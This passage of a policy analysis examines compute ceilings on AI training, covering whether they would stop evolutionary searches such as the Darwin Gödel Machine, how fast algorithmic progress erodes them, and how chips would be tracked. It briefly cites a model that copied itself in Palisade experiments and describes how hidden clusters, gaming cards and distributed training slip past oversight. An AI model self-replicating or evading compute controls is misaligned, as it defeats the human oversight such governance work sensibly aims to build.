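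An absolute ceiling on training would also put the leading companies on a more equal footing, because each would face the same maximum of $10^{24}$ FLOP, however many chips it owned. A limit on the share of compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable, like the one the AI Futures Project suggested for American companies, would preserve the differences between them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over.

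The comparison with superintelligence is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon. If progress slowed on its own, a treaty would have protected today's leading companies from competition with no benefit in return. A government could reduce this advantage by taxing the profits from existing models or requiring their owners to serve competitors on fair terms, but the draft treaty leaves this to each country.

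### State control over private computing

To check a ceiling, the state must know who has powerful chips and, above the limit, what they do with them. Keep the Future Human concedes that at the level of a country this "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. One method they list for monitored sites would let the treaty's council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. A government or council with that power could use it against a newspaper or an opposition party that depends on the same data centre.

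Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments can already ban dangerous technologies, and that banning one more would not lead to totalitarianism any more than nuclear arms treaties did. They add that their treaty would bind governments too, so no state could build technology it denied its citizens.

The comparison with weapons is only partly right. A ban on chemical weapons hardly affects ordinary life, because few people have another use for nerve gas. But businesses and scientists use powerful chips for many harmless purposes, so a regulator has to look at all the large users to find the few who are training forbidden models. Still, nearly everybody has fewer than eight H100s and would have nothing to report under any of the three proposals.

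Aguirre relies on different safeguards. He argues that enforcement would involve only a handful of large companies, and that regulators could receive automatic readings from the chips without seeing any data or models. Permission to run the chips could require signatures from several independent authorities, so no single government could switch them off. Scher and colleagues would also have several countries share control, and would limit the inspectors' powers by law. They note that the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it seizes private chips.

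Aguirre can promise little intrusion partly because his limits are so high. His ceiling on running a model equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, more than 6,000 times the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Finding every cluster of 17 chips would require far more inspection than monitoring a few companies. Supporters of the low ceiling therefore can't answer worries about liberty by pointing out how few companies the high ceiling would affect.

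The low ceiling would also affect more people over time. Keep the Future Human cites a study that found the cost of a given amount of computing power has fallen by about 30 per cent a year. If that continues, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $14,000 in 2035, and a limit that few individuals could afford to exceed in 2025 will restrict home computer enthusiasts. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity doesn't have to let chips keep improving. Halting improvement would prevent the ceiling from affecting home users, but governments would then have to control which chips companies may design as well as who may own them.

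## Whether a compute ceiling would stop evolutionary AI development

An evolutionary search uses computing power for every variant it makes and tests. The total is

$$C = G\times N\times E,$$

where $G$ is the number of generations, $N$ is the number of variants in each generation, and $E$ is the computation needed to make and test one variant. A search with 100 generations of 50 variants, at $10^{18}$ FLOP each, uses $5\times10^{21}$ FLOP. Eight H100s, the individual limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, could do that in 18 days. A ceiling limits only the product, so a developer can respond by making fewer variants or by testing each one more cheaply. Whether the ceiling stops the search depends mostly on $E$, which varies enormously with what is being evolved.

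### Evolving intelligence from scratch

Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence from nothing. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy, estimates how much computation all animal brains have done since the first neurons appeared. She assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 FLOP/s, and that $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time:

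$$10^{21}\times10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times10^{16}\ \text{s}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The arithmetic is sound. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or $1.9\times10^{16}$ seconds, so her rounding changes the total by less than a factor of two. The length of a generation does not affect the total, because longer lives mean fewer generations but more computation per animal.

Eight H100s do about $10^{23}$ FLOP a year and would need $10^{18}$ years to repeat evolution. A million H100s would need about eight trillion years. If it takes that much compute, nobody could repeat evolution, with or without a ceiling.

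A programmer could probably evolve intelligence with less computation than natural evolution used. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than necessary and that survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom write that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have little basis for choosing between these figures.

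| Orders of magnitude saved | Computation left | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{41}$ FLOP | $10^{18}$ years |
| 5 | $10^{36}$ FLOP | 10 trillion years |
| 10 | $10^{31}$ FLOP | 100 million years |
| 18 | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 1 year |
| 25 | $10^{16}$ FLOP | 3 seconds |

The last row is hard to believe. If it were right, an ordinary laptop could evolve human-level intelligence in a few hours, and researchers who have run evolutionary programs for decades would probably have seen it happen. A ceiling would make a difference only if the savings were about 14 to 18 orders of magnitude, so that a large data centre could evolve human-level intelligence but a person with eight chips could not.

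The starting figure could also be too low. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that it counts only neurons, although a simulation would also have to compute the environment they respond to. He estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion FLOP/s. That is negligible next to the $10^{25}$ FLOP/s for Cotra's worms, but a detailed planet with an atmosphere might need more than any supercomputer could provide. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists an estimate of $10^{60}$ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such detail, since an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

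Shulman and Bostrom start with a very wide range. They estimate that simulating $10^{25}$ neurons over a billion years in one year of computing would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s, or about $3\times10^{38}$ to $3\times10^{51}$ FLOP in total. The bottom of the range looks about a thousand times too low, because the least compute-intensive neuron models they mention need roughly 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives $10^{34}$ FLOP/s.

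They also warn that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, however rare that is, so its appearance here doesn't tell us how often the same process fails. Somebody who repeated evolution with all the compute it required might produce nothing more intelligent than worms.

### Evolving agents around a trained model

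Current systems avoid this cost by starting from a model somebody else trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run made 80 agents for about $22,000, so $G\times N$ was 80 and each agent cost about $275.

Zhang and colleagues report the cost in dollars, so the compute has to be estimated. If all the money had gone on renting H100s at $3 an hour, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, it would have paid for about 7,300 hours and $10^{22}$ FLOP, or roughly $1.3\times10^{20}$ per agent. The true figure is probably lower, because companies that sell access to models usually charge more than the chips cost them, and chips tend to run further below top speed when answering prompts than when training.

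Eight H100s could do $10^{22}$ FLOP in 37 days, compared with the two weeks the run took. On the same assumptions, they could test about 600 agents in a year on 60 SWE-bench tasks each, or 42,000 agents on the Polyglot tasks, which need less compute. These figures exclude the compute needed to write the agents. The owner would also have to replace Claude with a downloadable model that fits in the chips' memory.

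A ceiling on training would not apply to any of this computation, because the search uses the model only for inference. Aguirre's proposal also caps inference, but the run averaged about $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, one-hundredth of the rate at which he would require even a report.

A limit on owning chips would not cover this work either. Zhang and colleagues paid model providers for access over the internet, so they needed no AI chips of their own for the language models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put those providers' chips in monitored data centres, but it would let people keep using existing models.

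A training ceiling could still indirectly limit such searches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their system can do, and leave open whether a longer run would keep producing improvements. If nobody could train a better model, evolved agents could only make better use of existing ones.

### Searches that retrain the model

If a search also retrained the language model, as Zhang and colleagues envisage, $E$ would include training, and a ceiling would matter much more. If each variant took $10^{21}$ FLOP of further training, eight H100s could make about 100 variants a year. If each variant took as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, the same eight H100s would need 30 years to make one.

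A compute ceiling restricts these searches only if the regulator counts the whole search, including discarded variants. Suppose a developer starts from an existing model and runs 100 generations of 50 variants, giving each variant $10^{20}$ FLOP of further training. The search uses $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, five times the draft treaty's ceiling for further training. But the final model descends from only one variant in each generation, so the training along its own line totals $10^{22}$ FLOP, the level where the approval requirement begins. If the regulator counts each training run separately, every run is at a hundredth of that level.

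### How much compute new algorithms have needed

People can also use evolutionary methods to look for better training algorithms, and any success would weaken every ceiling. Nobody has measured how much compute such a search needs, but figures exist for discoveries by human researchers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading downloadable models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

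For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total computation used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some researchers gave him figures directly. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

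Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation. Most of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so the researchers didn't have to train a model to see whether it still learned as well. Some still needed a lot of hardware, such as a method of dividing training among many chips that used the equivalent of about 485 H100s.

Barnett finds that either a limit of eight H100s or a limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

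The hardware result rests on incomplete data, because the paper gives chip speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Thirteen of those 23 used hardware slower than eight H100s. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed more of the innovations by running the chips for longer. Of the 27 innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, 20 took less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, which eight H100s can do in about a year. The one that took the most would have needed nearly four years on the same chips.

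A fixed limit might restrict future researchers more. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers may have used more compute partly because they had more, and Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

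The study also understates how much compute innovation required. Barnett could count only published experiments, so he left out failed attempts, and he did not include later work confirming that an idea holds up in larger models. He also had no data on what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic discover and keep secret. The study does not cover improvements made after pretraining, which include most of what the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

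The missing failures matter especially for evolutionary search, which uses compute on bad variants as well as good ones. In a year, eight H100s could run 2,500 sets of experiments that each used as much compute as the transformer's, enough for a real search, but they couldn't finish one set that used as much as the most compute-intensive innovation's. A low ceiling would therefore leave room to evolve algorithms that can be proven in small tests, but would make it hard to find out which of them work in large models.

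*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that limits on compute could achieve more. In its model, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve the growth in task length. But the model is based on years when compute and algorithms were both improving steadily, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened without the added compute.

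### How fast a fixed ceiling weakens

Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of $r$ each year, and that the capability now takes $R$ times as much as the ceiling allows. It comes within reach after

$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln r}\ \text{years}.$$

The table applies this to a person whose eight H100s do $10^{23}$ FLOP in a year. DeepSeek-V3 took about 30 times that much, and a model at Aguirre's ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take 10,000 times the person's yearly total.

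| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold fall | DeepSeek-V3's level | Level of a $10^{27}$ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 3.1 years | 4.6 years | 12 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |

Many estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency are close to a factor of three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which compares several of them, cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3). It also cites an estimate of 3.22 a year based on the price of running downloadable models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

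Other methods give higher numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares generations of Meta's Llama models and gets factors between 4 and 8, although some of its intervals run from 1 to 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and arrives at 60 after weighting the levels by judgement. In the online discussion of that work, the figures are 16 to 26 for three levels that the most unusual models don't affect. This measure may suit a ceiling better than the others, since a regulator wants to know when somebody with little compute could catch up with today's leaders. But it depends on a few record-setting models and leaves out models whose training compute is secret.

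According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's 2020 report badly underestimated algorithmic progress. It assumed that each year algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient, but they became about three times as efficient. A regulator relying on her figure would have expected a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given result to take nearly nine years instead of two.

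A low ceiling might weaken more slowly than any of these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the overall rate at a factor of about 2.1 a year and attributes 88 per cent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. These were the switch from an older type of network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a related estimate that improvements which help equally at every scale added up to a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the compute needed for a given result would take about 26 years to fall tenfold.

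If this is right, people limited to small training runs would see few of the gains that made large runs so much more efficient. But the finding relies on extrapolation and covers only pretraining. Small models can also improve by learning from the output of larger ones, and existing large models would still be available for this.

A regulator could keep lowering the ceiling as methods become more efficient. To offset a threefold yearly improvement, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, by which time it would cover some home computers. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods. They want to use the time before then to make future human researchers more intelligent through biotechnology.

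### Which ceiling would restrict evolutionary work

A ceiling would directly restrict a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's only if it counted everything a person computes, including inference on rented chips. Barnett describes such a cap and gives $10^{21}$ FLOP a month as an example. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run would have used about ten months of that allowance, but testing 80 agents on the cheaper Polyglot tasks, at about $400, would have used only about six days.

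At the prices assumed above, the same allowance would buy roughly $2,100 of model use a month. A programmer who ran several coding agents all day might exceed that without running an evolutionary search. A tenfold lower cap would stretch the Polyglot search to about two months, but it would also limit everyone else to $210 of use a month. The cap couldn't restrict evolutionary searches without also restricting ordinary heavy use, because both consist of a model reading and writing code.

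| What evolves | Ceiling on training | Ceiling on chips owned | Ceiling on all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds from scratch, at biology's cost | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Agents around an existing model | No direct effect | Little effect, since people can rent | Effective only if very low |
| Models retrained in each generation | Effective if it counts the whole search | Effective if it also covers rented chips | Effective |
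| Algorithms tested in small experiments | Little effect | Little effect | Effective only if very low |

Falling prices would weaken even a strict cap on use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. Even at the slowest rate, a $22,000 search would cost about $270 after two years. A worldwide ceiling on training would probably slow this fall, which comes partly from training new models that are cheaper to run. A training ceiling would therefore restrict evolved agents more by limiting the models they run on than by limiting the search itself.

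## How chips would be tracked and the ceiling enforced

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of a compute ceiling into three tasks: bringing newly made chips under control, finding chips that are already hidden, and making sure monitored chips follow the rules. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work.) Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if governments lower the ceiling.

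*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to use and finds that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. The table lists the main methods by stage, along with a location tool that Nvidia made generally available a month after the paper.

| Stage | In use or ready | Needs engineering work | No working prototype |
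|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Factory monitoring, export limits on chipmaking machines | Full control of production | |
| Sale | Export licences, customs data | Worldwide chip register | |
| Location | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Timed signals to independent servers | Tamper-resistant location hardware |
| Rental | Billing records, closing accounts | Identity checks on all large customers | Proof of what a customer ran that keeps code and data secret |
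| Use | Power meters, sorting of jobs for cooperative customers | Sorting that works when customers try to evade it | Tamper-resistant meters and off-switches |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres | | |

### From the factory to the first owner

Production is the easiest stage to watch because so few companies take part. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could count nearly all new AI chips and check one company's figures against another's. If the memory makers had delivered enough memory for 1.2 million chips but the assembly plants reported only 1 million, the companies would have to explain the difference.

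Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking could control new chips even under a low ceiling, because inspectors would follow each chip individually. In the worst case, governments could halt production. They assess only whether this is technically possible, and governments would probably find a halt much harder to justify than to carry out.

A register could record each change of owner after a chip leaves the factory, as a land registry does for houses. Nobody keeps a worldwide register of AI chips. Customs data show that a shipment crossed a border, but not who has the chips a year later. A per-person limit can't work without a register, because other methods show where a chip is or what it does, not who owns it. Only a register could show that eight chips in Lyon and eight in Lille belong to the same person.

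### Checking where a chip is

A regulator can check a chip's location by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time $t$ proves that the chip is no farther away than

$$d=\frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia, but it can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Slow networks make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest owner may sometimes fail the test. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

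Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is good enough for export law, which usually depends on which country a chip is in. But the checks can't show whether 17 chips are in the same basement, as enforcing a limit per site would require.

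Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main tracking system already in operation. It estimates a chip's location from signal delays and readings taken on the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

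### Rented chips

Companies that rent out chips already record how many hours each customer uses, on which hardware, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. They need this information to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari rates the records as ready for regulators to use and considers customer identity checks an ordinary engineering task.

However, each company sees only its own customers. Eight H100s running all year provide about 70,000 chip-hours. A customer who bought 40,000 hours from each of two companies would exceed that total, but neither company would know. A per-person limit on rented chips would therefore need a shared record, like the ones lenders use to see a borrower's total debt. The limit would also not cover chips that people run on their own premises.

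### Meters and licences inside the chip

A cap on total FLOP would be easiest to enforce if each chip counted its own operations. The H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults. Owners can access them through the chip's basic software, so a regulator can't rely on them if the owner is dishonest.

Researchers have proposed chips that need a licence to keep working:

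1. An authority issues a licence for a certain number of operations and signs it cryptographically.
2. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits.
3. The chip subtracts the operations it performs from the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down, in one proposal to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

One design would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to disable part of it. The circuits would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100-sized chip, although Ansari doubts that circuits this small could resist serious attacks. Another design would seal a single supervising processor in a case with the AI chip. The processor would be easier to protect, but all the AI chip's data would have to pass through it, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip.

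Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If work had started at the end of 2026, these chips would become common between 2032 and 2034. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time the estimate allows.

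Even with a working meter, the authority would need a register of who owns each chip. Barnett's example of a monthly cap, $10^{21}$ FLOP, is about what one H100 does in 29 days at 40 per cent of its top speed. If the authority gave every chip that allowance, someone with ten chips would get ten times the cap. The meter would also count a film studio's rendering as AI training unless it could tell the two apart.

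### Inspection and disposal

Inspectors can already visit data centres and count chips without new technology, but they would need to make many visits. If they visited a random 10 per cent of sites each year, they would have only a 41 per cent chance of reaching any particular site within five years. Visits also work poorly if owners know when to expect them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this criticism of an American bill that requires only "periodic" audits.

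Ansari argues that governance hardware can deter companies and criminals as long as breaking into it costs more than obeying the rules. A state with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors could look for signs of damage. States could do more harm by tampering with the design before production, since every chip made from it would then have the same weakness.

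A register also has to record when chips stop working, or it will slowly fill with entries for chips that no longer exist and lose track of others that do. If owners retired one chip in 20 each year, a register of 20 million chips would have to record a million disposals. Inspectors could watch large batches being destroyed, but they would probably have to accept a recycling company's certificate from small owners.

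### Chips already sold

Tracking new chips does not cover the ones people already have. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 62,500 sites with 16 chips each.

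Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch had identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking just for large facilities. Smaller ones are much harder to recognise from outside. The training times below assume that the chips are as fast as H100s and run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to train with $10^{24}$ FLOP |
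|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 10 months |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing | 5 years |

Software that looked for data centres in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its test, but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records don't single out small data centres either, because millions of ordinary businesses use about 100 kilowatts.

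Satellites could therefore help to enforce Aguirre's high ceiling, but not the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site. A cluster of 100 chips would be about six times that limit and could reach the treaty's ceiling for new models in less than a year, probably without anyone outside noticing. To find it, a government would have to rely on sales records, owners' declarations and informers. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

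The hidden stock would shrink if no new chips joined it. If 15 per cent of hidden chips failed or became too expensive to run each year, about 44 per cent would remain after five years. But chips have kept reaching owners whom the rules exclude. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* reports Epoch's estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures attribute only 1.12 million chips to China, so the two estimates either count different chips or are very uncertain. Nvidia says the diversion found so far is insignificant.

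### Gaming cards

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. These cards are also fast enough to matter. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card of its 2025 generation, performs about 210 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision in the mode most suitable for training. Eight H100s are therefore as fast as

$$\frac{8\times 989}{210}\approx 38$$

gaming cards. At the launch price of $2,000 each, 38 cards would cost $76,000, less than a third of what eight H100s cost in 2025. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as eleven electric heaters, so few people could run them at home.

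Equal rated speed doesn't make the cards equally useful for training, because they differ in memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and an H100 has 80. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each of a model's weights, so a model with 30 billion weights needs about 480 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. That would fill six H100s or 15 RTX 5090s.

The cards then have to exchange data constantly, and their connections are slow. In the simplest kind of training, chips share their updates after every step. For a model with 30 billion weights, each set of updates is about 60 gigabytes. H100s in one server can send that much in well under a second. Gaming cards in one computer need about a second, and two computers on an ordinary home network need about eight minutes. A large training run takes many thousands of steps, so the cards would spend most of their time waiting.

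These weaknesses matter much less when the cards are used to evolve agents around a finished model. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine can test each variant separately, so the cards don't need to exchange updates. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments, takes about 27 gigabytes if each weight uses one byte, and just fits on a single card. So the hardest hardware to track is well suited to the kind of evolutionary search that a training ceiling doesn't cover.

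A government could put gaming cards on the register, but shops sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, nearly all to people who want to play games. Making sellers report large purchases would be less intrusive, and some countries already do this for chemicals that can be made into explosives. This would miss second-hand sales and cards bought a few at a time. The treaty draft's limit on memory would help only if inspectors knew about the cards. If the draft counted their memory the same way as an H100's, 40 cards at one site would reach the limit, compared with 76 if it counted only speed.

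### Training spread over many places

Inspections work best when large training runs need large data centres, but training may come to depend less on them. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that researchers don't yet know whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones. If they can, Ansari thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

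Distributed training weakens a limit per site more than a limit per person. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would all look legal to inspectors who didn't know the sites were working together, but a register of owners might show that one company owned them all. If a hundred willing volunteers owned them, the register would show nothing unusual.

### What tracking reveals about lawful work

A register shows who owns powerful chips but not what they use them for. Location checks also show where the chips are and when they are switched on. Billing records can reveal a business's plans, because a rival who saw the size and timing of a drug company's jobs might notice a large new project months before it was announced. Fleet Intelligence sends readings from customers' servers to a service that Nvidia runs, so customers have to trust their supplier with information about their operations. Inspectors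 who repeat a training run to check it need the code and the data, which could include medical records.

Sorting jobs automatically would also cast suspicion on lawful users. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time about both AI training and other work, and that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training. It would flag 95 of those jobs and 495 others, so about five in six flagged jobs would not be AI training.

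Some designs reveal less:

- Cloud companies could count each customer's chip-hours and report only those who come close to a limit, without looking at code or data.
- A chip could log cryptographic fingerprints of a model during training. Inspectors could later check a developer's account against the fingerprints, which do not by themselves reveal the model.
- A protected area inside the chip could certify that a job stayed below the limit, and reveal nothing else about it.

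Cloud companies could start counting chip-hours soon. The other designs need more research. The protected areas that Ansari reviewed could not yet cover a job running on many chips. Ansari warns that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict, since a regulator who sees less has to trust the hardware more.

With a limit on how many chips a person could own, the regulator might need only a register for people below the limit. With a FLOP cap, the regulator would learn more about their work, even if it saw only a monthly total.

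### Where the law stands

The United States is close to requiring a form of chip tracking, but only for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

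The version of the Chip Security Act approved in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several security measures, including on-site audits. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it accepts some of their existing security practices. The department would have a year to impose the security requirement. A House committee's press release, carried in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, makes the act sound stricter than it is by saying that it requires location verification. Eastland describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or monitoring of inventories.

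The chip industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm his account and had put nothing in writing, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports it. CSET found that having chips signal their location would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

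The act would let authorities locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That bill is the American proposal closest to what a compute ceiling would need.

Congress is also considering limits on who may buy or rent chips. The AI Overwatch Act would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one performance level and ban them from selling chips above a higher level to countries such as China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), which describes the bill at an earlier stage. The version cleared for the defence bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's November rule already covers some of this. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip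 Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) notes that a data centre can need a licence even for chips it already has if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 269 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not voted on it. According to a note in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, by Schneider, Patel and Nanos, the bill would cover only clusters large enough to train leading models for a single customer. Patel, a chip analyst, opposes it. One argument the three discuss is that a company can cut off a customer who rents its chips but has no such power over chips it has sold and shipped.

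Fear of China, more than fear of superintelligence, explains most of this activity. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects the latest push to a scandal at Nvidia and to allegations that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. None of these bills limits how many chips an American may own, and the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Governments also have no independent way to verify how much compute developers use. Ansari finds that the European Union's compute rules and the former American reporting order both relied on developers' own figures.

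### A ceiling in one country

If only one country capped compute, it would slow its own developers while those elsewhere carried on. Its residents could also rent chips abroad, or download models that foreign companies had trained above the limit and evolve agents around them at home.

The United States has some influence abroad because its export rules reach many of the companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. This influence could shrink as China builds its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind China is. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's efforts to make its own chips. Countries that import chips may also refuse hardware that a foreign government can switch off.

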